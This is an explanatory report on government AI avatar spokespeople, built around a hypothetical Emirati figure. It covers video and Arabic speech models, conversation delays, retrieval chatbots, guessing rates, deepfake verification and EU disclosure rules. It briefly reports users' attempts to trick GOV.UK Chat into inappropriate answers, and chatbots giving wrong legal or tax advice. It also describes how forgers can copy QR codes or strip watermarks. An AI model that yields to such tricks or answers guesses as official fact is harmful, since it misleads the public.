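Live Avatar, a real-time system from Alibaba and several universities, has 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and was trained on 400,000 clips of people talking. On 15 test videos of more than five minutes each, it scored 7.16 for lip synchrony and 0.97 for identity, which measures how well the figure keeps looking like the same person. OmniAvatar scored higher on lip synchrony, at 8.00, but only 0.66 on identity. An office that chose software by lip scores alone could end up with a spokesman who looks like a different person by the end of a speech.

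Huang and colleagues keep the face stable by adding noise to the model's memory of recent frames, which blurs small errors before the model can copy them. The model takes the face itself from a single fixed frame. When they stored clean frames instead of noisy ones, the identity score fell to 0.81. Their method assumes that the person and background hardly change, so it suits a spokesman at a desk better than one walking through a research station.

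Newer systems still involve trade-offs. In one comparison in *Vorch-Human* (2026), the paper's own model came first on six of ten measures, including likeness to the reference face, but LongCat-Video-Avatar-1.5 matched lip movements to speech more closely. Developers can now build on existing models with much less data. *AptAvatar* (2026) adapts one for production use with about 400 hours of video.

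Good live video takes a lot of computing power. Runway's model has about 57 billion parameters and produces 24 frames per second at 704 × 1088 pixels. In seven weeks of public use, it averaged more than 23.5 frames per second in 99.5% of sessions lasting at least a second. But each conversation occupies four H100s, powerful data-centre chips from Nvidia, so a thousand simultaneous conversations would need 4,000 of them. AVTR-1 is far smaller, with 153 million parameters in its movement model, and can run on some graphics cards made for home computers. The office has to render a scripted video only once, however many people watch it.

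### Arabic speech

Zayed will almost certainly need to speak Arabic, which is harder to synthesise well than English. Arabic writing normally leaves out the short vowels, so one spelling can stand for several words. The letters *ʿ-l-m* can be read as *ʿilm* ("science"), *ʿalam* ("flag") or *ʿallama* ("he taught"). The office promotes polar science, and a system that chose the wrong vowels could easily make Zayed say "flag" instead of "science".

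Small marks above and below the letters can show the vowels. *Thaka at KSAA-2026 Task 2* (2026), an entry in a competition to restore these marks automatically, notes that models working from text alone struggle, particularly with dialect. A recording of the sentence can settle cases that the spelling leaves open, but a speech synthesiser has only the text.

Software can also learn to read Arabic without the marks. In the experiments in *More Data, Fewer Diacritics* (2026), models that read marked text generally sounded better, but the gap narrowed as training data grew. The paper comes with a public model that reads ordinary unmarked Arabic. Marking names and ambiguous words by hand would still be sensible for an official statement, since it takes only minutes.

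The makers also have to choose a variety of Arabic. Formal Arabic is the normal choice for official statements, but it differs in vocabulary and pronunciation from the Gulf dialect that Emiratis speak at home. Formal Arabic might sound stiff from a figure meant to appeal to young people on Instagram. If the figure took questions, its software would also have to handle dialect, whichever variety it answered in.

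*NADI 2026* (2026), a report on an Arabic speech-processing competition, lists systems for Gulf, Egyptian and Levantine Arabic but calls dialect synthesis "severely under-resourced" compared with English and formal Arabic. Developers mainly lack good recordings with matching text.

Speech synthesis for Arabic dialects is improving. *Habibi* (2026) presents a single open system that covers more than 12 regional dialects and doesn't need vowel marks in the text. It was trained on formal Arabic first and then on the dialects. On a new test of over 11,000 utterances in seven dialect groups, it matched or beat models built for a single dialect, and it was competitive with a commercial ElevenLabs model in both human ratings and automatic measures. *Ramsa* (2026) adds a large collection of Emirati speech that developers can use for both recognition and synthesis.

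Kravtsov and colleagues used English audiobooks, among other data, to adapt the part of AVTR-1 that processes speech, so anyone using it for an Arabic-speaking figure would also have to test the lip movements in Arabic.

### A 60-second statement in two languages

Suppose the office wants to announce a polar expedition in a one-minute video in Arabic and English. Staff write about 150 words of English and a matching Arabic text, which will probably have fewer words because Arabic attaches articles and many prepositions to the word that follows. An official approves both versions. Staff then prepare the texts for the synthesiser by writing numbers out as words and adding vowel marks to the names of people and places.

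The synthesiser produces two recordings, which are rarely exactly the same length. Someone who speaks both languages listens to them before anyone makes a video, since a wrong vowel is easiest to fix then. If the voice says the Arabic word for "flag" instead of "science", staff mark the word and generate the sentence again.

The video model then runs twice with the same reference picture, once for each language's recording, because the lip movements differ. At 25 frames per second, a one-minute announcement needs 1,500 frames in each language, or 3,000 in all. At Live Avatar's speed of 45 frames per second on five H100s, generating them takes a little over a minute. Live Avatar's developers built it from WanS2V, a slower model that ran at 0.25 frames per second in their tests and would need more than three hours. Either speed is acceptable for a scripted announcement.

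Staff then watch both videos in full, looking for changes in the face, odd fingers and lips out of sync with the sound. They also compare the two versions, because a gesture that suits one sentence in English may fall on a different sentence in Arabic. If something is wrong, they generate that part again and check that it joins smoothly with the rest. Then they add captions and publish the videos. People will probably spend far longer writing, translating and checking the statement than the computers spend generating the videos.

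### The delay in a live conversation

A live figure has no time for this kind of review. It has to recognise what the person asked, compose an answer, voice it and draw the first frame while the person waits. Kravtsov and colleagues add up a typical delay, measured from the moment the person stops speaking:

| Stage | Delay (ms) |
|---|---|
| Carrying the person's voice to the avatar's server | 114 |
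| Recognising the speech and detecting that the person has finished | 300 |
| Starting to compose the answer | 650 |
| Collecting the first sentence | 20 |
| Starting to voice it | 120 |
| Passing sound between servers | 10 |
| Preparing and drawing the first speaking frame | 454 |
| Carrying sound and picture back to the person | 89 |
| Total | 1,757 |

The 454 ms is an average measured over ten exchanges, while the other figures are published reference values and assumptions. Much of the delay is deliberate, because the movement model needs the next fifth of a second of speech to position the lips in advance. A faster chip would not remove that wait.

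Agarwal and colleagues measured a median delay of 2.13 seconds in live test sessions of their system. The outside service that processed the question and voiced the answer took 1.42 seconds, and the video system took about half a second. The pause is noticeable because people in conversation leave an average gap of only about 0.2 seconds. Interrupting the figure is also awkward, because it keeps talking for a median of 0.78 seconds after the system registers the interruption.

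A more radical design combines listening, answering, speaking and drawing in one model. *Wan-Streamer v0.1* (2026), from Alibaba, reports a total delay of about 550 ms, including 350 ms allowed for the network. But its picture was only 192p, too coarse for a lifelike official spokesman. Agarwal and colleagues cite a later version that, according to its title, has a higher resolution with the same delay.

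Other systems are slower, mostly because of the steps before the video model starts. In *InteractiveAvatar* (2026), the first frame arrives after about 2.6 seconds, including 1.6 seconds to produce the spoken answer. The system in *A Platform for Interactive AI Character Experiences* (2026) takes 4.7 seconds, partly because it takes one second to rewrite each answer to suit the character's personality and another 0.6 seconds to predict an emotion. It plays a "thinking" animation of the character to cover the delay.

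An official spokesman would probably need extra steps, such as looking up approved documents or checking an answer for errors. The shortest delays depend on starting to speak before the answer is complete. In the 1,757 ms budget, the voice starts once the first sentence is ready, while the language model may still be writing the rest. If the office had software check the whole answer first, Zayed would take longer to start speaking.

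## Who writes the words, and what work is saved

An avatar speaks whatever text its software receives, so it is only as accurate as the source of that text. A government can have people write and approve the script, have a language model draft it for people to approve, or let a language model answer the public live. Zayed's office has not disclosed which of these it uses.

### From the office's position to the spoken sentence

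In the polar expedition example, the office's position might be that four Emirati scientists will leave in January if a partner university can confirm a ship.

If people write the script, a press officer turns this position into a few sentences, the polar team checks the facts and a senior official approves the text. A translator then translates it into the other language. If the press officer leaves out the condition about the ship, the polar team can put it back, and if they miss it, the senior official may notice. Staff can also catch mistranslations and faults in the voice or picture before publication.

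If a language model drafts the script, the press officer types in some notes and gets a text within seconds. The polar team and the senior official still read it, so the office has as many chances to catch errors, but the errors are different. A press officer might forget to mention the ship but is unlikely to invent a fact. A model may add that this is the country's first polar expedition because announcements of expeditions often include such a claim. The approver then has to check statements that nobody in the office made, and a busy official may read a polished draft less critically than a rough one. The press officer could help by noting a source beside each fact before passing the draft on.

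In live use, somebody asks Zayed when the scientists leave. Software finds the office's statement, the model writes "They leave in January", and the avatar speaks it. The answer omits the statement's condition about the ship, and no official has read it. People can prevent such errors when they choose the documents, write the model's instructions and test it. They can also read the conversation records later and fix the cause.

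Software can check an answer before the avatar speaks it, but the questioner then has to wait longer. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, took an average of 10.7 seconds to produce a written answer in tests, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Its developers considered showing the start of each answer while the model wrote the rest, but they would first have to redesign some of the safety checks. A ten-second wait that is tolerable on a phone screen would be very awkward with a lifelike avatar looking at the questioner in silence.

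### How retrieval works

A live system can answer from documents that the institution has approved. This is retrieval, and the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how it works there:

1. Developers choose the documents. GOV.UK Chat uses only guidance from the government's own website, and its software gives priority to authoritative, up-to-date pages and excludes any that contain personal information.
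2. Software splits each page into passages and keeps the headings attached, so that a paragraph about students doesn't lose the heading that limits it to students.
3. A separate model converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages on similar subjects get similar numbers even if they share few words.
4. When a question arrives, one check blocks inappropriate requests. A language model also sorts greetings and requests for advice from questions that the guidance can answer.
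5. Software converts the question into numbers in the same way and finds the passages with the closest match. It then moves the more current and relevant types of document up the list.
6. The language model receives the question and the best passages, with an instruction to base its answer only on them and to cite the pages.
7. A final check examines the answer before the user sees it.

Without documents, a model has to answer from what it learned in training, which may include little about a small office's expedition. If it is given the right passage, the model mostly needs to rephrase it, so it is less likely to make things up. But it may still go beyond the passages, even when instructed to stick to them.

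### Where retrieval still goes wrong

Sometimes no document contains the answer to a question. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested an Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union. The University of Iceland was preparing to reopen it before the referendum planned for 29 August 2026 on resuming membership talks. The system answered 287 questions twice, once from its own archive and once from the open web, and five experts reviewed 449 of the answers. The archive held about 670 relevant articles by experts, but all dated from 2011 to 2013. When the archive did not cover a question, the system reported this and did not invent an answer.

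The experts flagged archive sources much less often than web sources, and only for being out of date. An outdated document can be more dangerous than a missing one because the model can answer from it with no obvious sign of a problem. If Zayed's documents included last year's expedition plan, he could give the wrong departure date and cite an official page for it.

Giving the system web access filled most of the gaps but brought in worse material. The experts flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web answers they reviewed (35%), almost always as untrustworthy or irrelevant. An answer's fluency did not indicate the quality of its sources. When Einarsson and colleagues gave the model a list of trusted sites to prefer, those sites' share of its citations rose only from 12% to 21%. An office that wants its spokesman to rely on approved sources therefore has to block the others in software.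 A language model wrote the test questions from material on the referendum debate, so real users might have exposed other problems.

A question can also contain a false premise. If someone asks why the UAE cancelled its polar programme, the search will find passages about the programme that don't mention a cancellation. Some models will point this out, but others may offer a plausible reason, such as the cost, and the office's spokesman will have confirmed a cancellation that never happened. Journalists deliberately ask loaded questions, so the office would need to test how Zayed handles false premises before letting it take questions.

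The answer may also depend on the language. Einarsson and colleagues note that models still do better in English than in Icelandic on the same task. The gap between English and Arabic is probably smaller, because Arabic has far more speakers and text to learn from than Icelandic. But the documents can differ too, as the English and Arabic announcements of Zayed do. A system with both in its archive could easily tell an Arabic speaker that he is interactive and leave the word out for an English speaker, and an official text would support each answer.

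### Results from London and New York

GOV.UK Chat is one of the better documented government chatbots. Its developers tested it in two public pilots. In the web pilot, 10,136 users asked 23,838 questions, and in the GOV.UK phone app pilot, 641 users asked 2,670 questions over four weeks. Subject experts and automated tools assessed the answers. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest measurement to 90% in the latest. The assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published guidance, and many of the answers that failed covered only part of the question.

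The chatbot now answers 88% of the questions within its subject area. If the 90% accuracy figure applies to the answers it gives, about 79 of every 100 such questions get a fully accurate answer, nine get a deficient one and 12 get none. Users also tried 508 times to trick it into giving inappropriate answers, and according to the Government Digital Service, the chatbot's safety checks stopped every attempt. That is encouraging for anyone planning a live AI spokesman who wants to avoid what happened to Malaysia's PMX AI.

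The satisfaction figures are much weaker evidence. In a follow-up survey of app users, 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, but the analysis for that pilot covered only 45 responses, so those percentages would be 33 and 29 people. With so few responses, the 73% could be off by about 13 points either way through chance alone, and people who liked the tool may have been more willing to reply.

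The UK government officially launched the GOV.UK Chat chatbot in the GOV.UK app in May 2026. Users can ask it questions instead of searching 80,000 pages of guidance, according to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026). The app then had 563,000 registered users, who could opt in to the chatbot, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*. In August, the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still described it as "experimental".

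The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance for people on low incomes, tried the GOV.UK chatbot in the month it launched. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports a good answer about bank interest but a wrong one about giving a house to a sister. The chatbot said no capital gains tax would arise, although the law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value. It also told someone with a £33,000 pension that they could keep their winter fuel payment, although other income could have taken them over the £35,000 limit. The answer later suggested checking total income, but a person in a hurry might stop at the opening "No". People listening to an avatar cannot skim ahead to the qualification and may leave before they hear it.

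LITRG found accuracy below the official 90%, though in a small sample limited to tax questions. The official figure would not show how accurate Zayed is. *CIVI* (2026), a study of how AI systems answer questions about public services, points out that a model's accuracy in one country does not establish its reliability in another, because the correct answers differ.

New York City's chatbot for business owners had a worse record. The city launched it in September 2023 to explain regulations. It told users they could refuse cash, which a city law forbids, and that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. The city responded with disclaimers and some corrections. It also appeared to restrict the questions the chatbot would answer, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

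Two years after the launch, auditors still found serious faults. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) cites the agency's own analysis, in which the chatbot failed to answer 23 of 48 questions that it should have answered, including one about who the mayor was. The chatbot gave the auditors no information about business rubbish collection when they first asked, but gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. Changing "nyc" to "NYC" could also change the response.

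The agency replied that the chatbot was over 95% accurate. The auditors objected that the agency had divided by the number of prompts it had recorded instead of the number of questions people asked. Using the number of questions, accuracy in August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%. The two sides also disagreed about user feedback. In July and August people asked more than 2,200 questions, and 50 of the 70 who rated an answer disliked it. The auditors reported 71% negative feedback, while the agency divided by all responses and got about 2%. Neither figure measures satisfaction well, because annoyed users are probably more likely to leave a rating, and users who don't leave one aren't necessarily happy.

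Mayor Zohran Mamdani called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February. The chatbot's recalculated accuracy was close to GOV.UK Chat's 90%, although the two teams measured different things. If an office publishes only an accuracy percentage for its spokesman, it therefore leaves out the most important information, including how it counted unanswered questions and how serious the mistakes were.

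### How often models guess

A model that cannot answer a question correctly can decline or guess, and current models differ enormously in how often they guess. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of this for the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis. It had 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, and told models to answer only if they were confident. The guessing rate, which the firm calls the hallucination rate, is

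$$H = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

where $i$ is the number of wrong answers, $p$ the number that are only partly correct and $a$ the number of questions the model declined. Correct answers do not count. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, 10 wrong and two partly right and declines the other 28, its guessing rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at its maximum effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate of any model, at 4%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The rate was 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

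Suppose the public asks an official spokesman 10,000 questions, and the model behind him cannot answer 500 of them correctly. If he guesses on 59% of those 500, he makes about 295 wrong official statements. If he guesses on 4%, he makes about 20 and mostly declines to answer the other 480.

The example assumes that both models would fail on the same number of questions, which is unlikely. Carbon answered 58% of the test correctly and Argon only 48%, so a spokesman built on Argon would probably decline more often. But Argon gave wrong answers to only about 2% of all the questions, compared with nearly 5% for Carbon. A government office may well prefer Argon despite its lower score, since declining to answer rarely causes an incident.

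These rates cannot predict how a spokesman with retrieval would perform, because the models in the test had no documents or search tools. Good documents would turn many of the 500 failures into correct answers. But retrieval could also introduce errors. For example, even a model that almost never guesses will repeat last year's departure date if it retrieves an outdated page.

### The work that remains

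The three arrangements leave different work for people:

| Task | People write the script | A model drafts the script | A model answers live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding the office's position | People | People | People, in advance |
| Drafting | People | Model, from people's notes | Model |
| Clearing the text | People | People | No person before the answer; staff can review it later |
| Translating | Software or people, with a human check | Software or people, with a human check | Model, without a human check |
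| Presenting and filming | Software | Software | Software |
| Maintaining the documents and reading the conversations | Not needed | Not needed | People, continuously |

A scripted avatar saves the presenter's time and the work of filming, and the office can produce a version in a second language without a second presenter. Software can also translate the first draft, though someone still has to check the translation. But the office still has to decide its position, put it into words and get the right people to agree, as it would for a written press release. If a model drafts the text, the press officer saves some writing time but spends part of it checking the draft.

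Live answers can save much more, because the office no longer needs a person for every reply, but they also create new work for a press office. For the web pilot of GOV.UK Chat, staff scored 419 conversations and 1,084 question-and-answer pairs. Lawyers, content designers and security testers helped develop the safety checks. In Iceland, five experts spent about eight weeks reviewing answers before the service reached any users.

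Whether a live system saves staff time depends on how many questions come in. Suppose a press officer needs 15 minutes to answer a question and maintaining the system takes 80 hours of staff time a month. With 200 questions a month, answering by hand takes 50 hours, so the system adds 30 hours of work. With 2,000 questions, it saves 420 hours, provided its answers are good enough. The actual saving would be smaller, since many people who chat with an avatar would never have written to the office.

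Governments have given several reasons for using AI spokespeople, including saving labour. Ukraine's foreign ministry introduced Victoria Shi partly to free diplomats' time. But people still wrote and checked her texts, so using her saved at most the work of reading 11 short statements to a camera.

The British government has a stronger case. It wants GOV.UK Chat to reduce pressure on public helplines, according to MLex's *AI chatbot for UK govt services advice to be rollout nationally* (2026). LITRG reports that those lines receive more than 100,000 calls a day. Some people in the pilots said the chatbot had saved them a call, but the Government Digital Service gave no count of calls avoided. The two pilots together handled about 26,500 questions, roughly a quarter of one day's calls, so they could not have shown a national effect.

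Mariam Almheiri gave wider engagement as the reason for launching Zayed and did not mention saving staff time. Wider engagement is the more plausible aim because the office is small and the public probably sends it few routine questions.

These cases are poor evidence about public relations jobs in general, because no government has linked its AI spokesperson to a number of press posts lost or created. The tasks most at risk are presenting, filming, voice recording and routine translation. Institutions often buy these from freelancers and agencies, so cuts may not show up in their own staff numbers. Press officers are more likely to see their work change. They would write less and spend more time checking drafts, updating documents and handling questions that the system declined, which tend to be harder. Some GOV.UK Chat users, for example, wanted an adviser who could see their personal records.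 The system does not offer this, and its developers hope eventually to pass such users on to human staff.

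## How viewers can tell the real spokesman from a fake

Even if the office approves every word Zayed speaks, other people can make a video of him saying something else. Software can animate a single picture, and newspapers have already published one of him. Once the office releases a recording of him speaking, a forger can copy his voice too. Gulf News has reported a government warning about deepfake scams that impersonate officials of the UAE's human resources ministry.

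Signs of AI generation don't show that a video of Zayed is fake, because his genuine videos are AI-generated too and may have the same faults. In a video of a human minister, clear signs such as odd fingers or a face that slowly changes suggest a fake, as do subtler traces that detection software can find. Better picture quality doesn't show that a video of Zayed is genuine, since a forger with newer software could produce a more convincing version of him.

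Viewers therefore need proof of who published a video. They could get it from an official account, a QR code, a signed record attached to the file or an invisible watermark. So far the office has publicly offered only an official account.

### The official account

Viewers can check, without special software, whether a video appears on the office's Instagram account. If it does, it normally comes from the office, although a hacker could take over the account.

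Many people will see Zayed outside the office's own account, perhaps in a clip that a relative forwards on WhatsApp. To check the clip, they have to open the account and look for the same video. Not finding it is only weak evidence that the clip is fake, because the office may have deleted the video or posted it as an Instagram story, which normally disappears after 24 hours. A forger can also open an account whose name differs from the real one by one letter.

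### Ukraine's QR code

The QR code in each of Victoria Shi's videos linked to a text version of her comment on the Ukrainian foreign ministry's site. If the code was missing or led to another site, viewers were to treat the video as fake, according to Odessa Journal's *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs has introduced a digital persona*.

The code is part of the video image, so it usually survives compression and screen recording. It is also cheap, since the ministry needed only a web page for each comment. But people watching on a phone cannot scan the code with that phone's camera, so they need a screenshot or a second device. A genuine video also fails the test if someone crops out the code.

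A bigger weakness is that the code identifies a page, not a video. A forger can copy the code from a genuine video into a fake one, and it will still lead to the ministry's real site. Viewers who check only the address won't notice the fake unless they also compare the speech with the text on the page, and the difference may be as small as a changed date. Putting the original video on the page would make the comparison easier, especially for people who don't read the language.

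### A signed provenance record

A provenance record is signed data attached to a file that identifies who published it and lets software detect later changes. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. If Zayed's office used it, the process would be roughly this:

1. Software calculates a hash of the finished video, a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. Changing the video in any way produces a different hash.
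2. The software puts the hash into a record with other information, such as the publisher, the date and the use of AI.
3. The office signs the record with a private key, a secret number that only it holds. A certificate links the matching public key to the office's name.
4. A viewer's software calculates the hash again and compares it with the one in the record. It then checks the signature with the public key and checks that the certificate comes from an authority it trusts.

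If a forger changes a frame or attaches the office's record to a different video, the hashes no longer match. The forger can make a new record but cannot sign it as the office without the private key. A valid record is therefore much stronger evidence than a QR code that a video came from the office.

Viewers still have to check who signed the video. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, bases trust on the signer's identity. If the only signature belongs to the company whose software made the video, it proves little, because a forger could use the same software. The office could add its own signature through an identity assertion, which Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* describes as a trust signal separate from the software's.

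*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a valid record also does not prove that the content is true. This is a serious limitation for a news photograph, but it matters less for an official spokesman, because the viewer mainly wants to know whether the office made the statement.

The main practical problem is that records get lost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file remove them. Suppose 1,000 genuine and 1,000 forged copies of Zayed's videos are circulating. If 95% of the genuine copies have lost their record and the forgeries never had one, 950 of the 1,950 copies without a record, nearly half, are genuine.

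*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that a missing record would be a useful warning only if records were attached to all content, synthetic or not. This condition is easier to meet for a single spokesman, since the office could sign all his videos, but the platforms would still have to preserve the records.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes weaknesses in the standard and in the tools that check it. In one case it covers, Adam Horshack used a Nikon camera to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later Adobe's tool still reported the signature as valid. Another tool reported it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. If somebody stole the office's key, forgeries could therefore still pass some checks after the office had cancelled the key.

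The researchers also replaced the time stamp on an image without the checking tools detecting the change. An attacker could use this to present an old statement by Zayed as new. Records can also fail on genuine files. An image from a C2PA pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file was unchanged. C2PA intends signatures with trusted time stamps to remain checkable indefinitely, but an office evidently cannot rely on that yet.

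Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on C2PA yet for high-stakes uses such as journalism or legal evidence. Young and colleagues at Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, are more optimistic, provided that publishers combine the C2PA record with a watermark.

### An invisible watermark

Software adds an invisible watermark by making tiny changes to the picture or sound that people don't notice but a decoder can read. A robust watermark can survive some editing and compression. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) explains that it holds less information than a provenance record but can link to a fuller record stored elsewhere.

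A watermark that shows only that AI made the video cannot identify the real Zayed, since AI made the forgery too. The watermark has to identify the office or lead to the office's signed record. Young and colleagues recommend combining a watermark with a signed record, so that if uploading the video removes the record, a decoder can read an identification number from the watermark and use it to retrieve the record.

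Attackers might also remove the office's watermark from a genuine video to make it look forged, or copy the watermark into a forgery. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) cites research in which specially made content was matched to another file's legitimate record through this kind of watermark link. The viewer would then have to compare the two videos, as with a copied QR code.

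If anyone can use the decoder, attackers can keep editing a video until the decoder no longer finds the mark, but if only a few organisations can use it, ordinary viewers must ask one of them to check.

### A forged announcement

Suppose the office used all four methods, and a forged video spread on WhatsApp. In it, Zayed announces that foreign scientists must pay a new visa fee by Friday or lose their places on a polar expedition. The forger has copied the QR code from a genuine video about the expedition.

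A scientist who scans the code reaches the office's real site and finds a page about the right expedition, with nothing obviously wrong. The page does not mention a fee, but someone worried about Friday's deadline may not read enough of it to notice. The table compares what each check would show for this video and for a genuine one that a friend has forwarded.

| Check | Forged video | Genuine video, forwarded |
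|---|---|---|
| Official account | The video is missing | The video is there, unless the office has removed it |
| QR code | Leads to the real site, but the text has no fee | Leads to the real site, and the text matches |
| Provenance record | None, one that fails the check, or one with another signer's name | Often lost; valid if it survives |
| Watermark | No office mark, unless the forger has copied one | Usually still readable |

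The scientist's safest course is to open the office's account or site independently and look for the announcement there. If the office found such a forgery, it could also post a denial on both.

Neither Zawya's copy of the launch statement nor the version on the Abu Dhabi Media Office's site mentions a QR code, provenance record or watermark that viewers could use to check Zayed's videos. The press reports of his launch don't describe one either. His videos may still carry a hidden mark, because some AI generators add provenance records automatically, but viewers can hardly use a mark that the office hasn't told them to look for.

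### The UAE's rules on AI images

On 29 September 2026 the UAE's National Media Authority warned people not to use AI to generate images or videos of national symbols or public figures without official approval. It said doing so would violate the country's media content standards (Ata, 2026, *UAE warns against AI-generated images of national symbols, public figures without approval*). The standards also ban false or misleading material and require respect for national symbols, state institutions and the system of government.

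Zayed is an invented person, so he may not count as a public figure. A forged announcement in his name would probably still break the ban on misleading material. The rules might also cover a joke about him, since they require respect for institutions as well as accuracy.

The government also has security reasons for acting against fakes. Two weeks before the warning, Noura Al Kaabi, a minister of state, said the UAE had treated fake news as a security threat during the Iran war, and told a summit in Dubai that misinformation could become a weapon if combined with AI (Al Shouk, 2026, *Fake news treated as security threat during Iran war, says UAE minister*). In wartime, a forged spokesman who told residents to leave a city could do harm even if people believed him for only an hour.

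The rules may deter forgers inside the UAE and give the authorities grounds to act against them. They are much weaker against an anonymous forger abroad, because the UAE would need help from a platform or another government. Even if a platform removed a forged video, copies would remain on people's phones. The rules also don't help viewers recognise a forgery, since an unapproved video can look exactly like an approved one.

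### Telling viewers that the speaker is artificial

Viewers of a genuine, correctly signed video could still believe that Zayed is a human official, because proof of origin does not show whether the speaker is a real person. A forged video can also carry an accurate "AI-generated" caption, so the caption does not show that a video is genuine.

The European Union requires disclosure under Article 50 of its AI Act. Some duties fall on providers, who develop AI systems or have them developed and offer them under their own name, and others on deployers, who use them. Three matter for an AI spokesperson:

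- Providers of systems that converse with people must ensure that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This has applied since 2 August 2026.
- Providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output in a form that software can read. This has applied since 2 August 2026 for new systems and since 2 December 2026 for those already on the market before August, as Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, explains.
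- Deployers who make deepfakes must disclose that AI generated or altered them. This has also applied since 2 August 2026.

Zayed could count as a deepfake even though he isn't known to copy anyone. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) extend the term to people who could plausibly exist, including realistic AI-generated avatars, if the content could mislead viewers about its authenticity. They also apply the transparency obligations to deployers outside the EU who direct their content there or post deepfakes on the globally accessible internet.

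On that reading, the office should probably label the videos it posts for an international audience. The label must be visible or audible by the time people first encounter the video, so an invisible watermark is not enough. The duty does not cover videos the office generated before 2 August, such as any it made for the launch.

Article 50 exempts AI-written text on matters of public interest from labelling if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility, but it does not exempt deepfake videos. The office could therefore publish an approved statement as text without a label, but would have to label a video of Zayed reading it. If he also answered questions, his provider would have to ensure that people knew they were talking to an AI.

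Fines can reach €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. But the guidelines are not binding, and a European regulator would find it very hard to collect a fine from the office of a foreign head of state. It would be easier to collect one from a company that supplied the avatar software and also sold it in Europe.

The UAE media authority's warning concerns approval and misleading content, and Ata's report of it does not mention labels. Neither the launch statement nor its coverage mentions a UAE rule requiring the office to label Zayed as AI-generated. The office called him "AI-powered" when it introduced him, but someone who receives a forwarded clip may not have seen the announcement. A permanent caption in each video would be a simple way to inform those viewers, although a forger could copy it.

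## Whether audiences listen to and trust an AI speaker

A caption that identifies Zayed as AI-generated may also change how people take what he says. This matters because the office's main claim about him is that he will bring "deeper, more meaningful engagement", especially with younger people. Engagement could mean that people watch him, learn something from him, believe him or think better of the office. A spokesman can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a clip that people share as a joke may get many views without informing anybody.

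Neither the office nor the press has published audience figures for Zayed, and nobody appears to have tested a government avatar on people in the Gulf. The closest evidence comes from experiments with news presenters, health posts, policy messages and campaign chatbots, many of them conducted in the United States.

### Whether people watch

Muhammad Ali, a doctoral student who researches AI news anchors, has found that younger viewers are more willing to get their news from AI, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Good evening, I’m an A.I., and this is your nightly news* (2026). He also says that AI videos are drawing views and making money on social media. The article gives no figures for either claim. In mid-2025, YouGov surveyed about 2,000 adults in each of six countries and found scepticism about AI presenters, according to Reporterzy.info's *Journalism in the age of AI*.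 None of the six countries was Arab.

Zayed's lifelike appearance may help him with some viewers. In *New research reveals who young adults choose to deliver news*, Powers describes sessions in which 46 American undergraduates each designed an AI presenter. They disliked robotic voices and odd-looking fingers and eyes, and many wanted a presenter who resembled someone familiar or looked like them. An Emirati-looking spokesman might therefore appeal more to viewers at home than abroad, where much of the office's audience is. But few of the students had seen an AI presenter before, and designing one for a study doesn't show that they would choose to watch one in their own time.

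An earlier Chinese study, Xue, Li and Jin's *What Do You Think of AI?* (2022), had a contrary result on appearance. Viewers were most attracted to female AI anchors that did not look human but had humanlike voices. Avatars have since improved a great deal, so the result may reflect how unconvincing the humanlike ones were in 2022.

Better videos or a more polished avatar may not be enough to bring viewers back. *Willingness to Read AI-Generated News Is Not Driven by Their Perceived Quality* (2024), an experiment with 599 people in Switzerland, found that rating AI-generated articles as good did not make people more willing to read them, though it studied written news rather than video.

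### Whether people learn anything

*The Disclosure Dilemma*, by Long, Oyewole and colleagues, tested AI labels on social media posts from a real public health agency, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In December 2024, the researchers showed four of the posts to 1,500 American adults. Some saw a badge and a caption stating that AI had generated or edited the message, and others saw either no label or a statement that the CDC had not used AI. As far as the researchers knew, people had made all the posts, so differences between the groups came from the labels, not the quality of the content.

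Participants answered two questions about each post and got an average of 6.3 out of 8 right, or 79%. An AI label reduced the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) by about 17%. Starting from 79%, that leaves about 76% of answers right, a loss of roughly a quarter of a question out of eight. Long and colleagues describe this as people knowing 17% less of the content, which makes the loss sound larger than it was.

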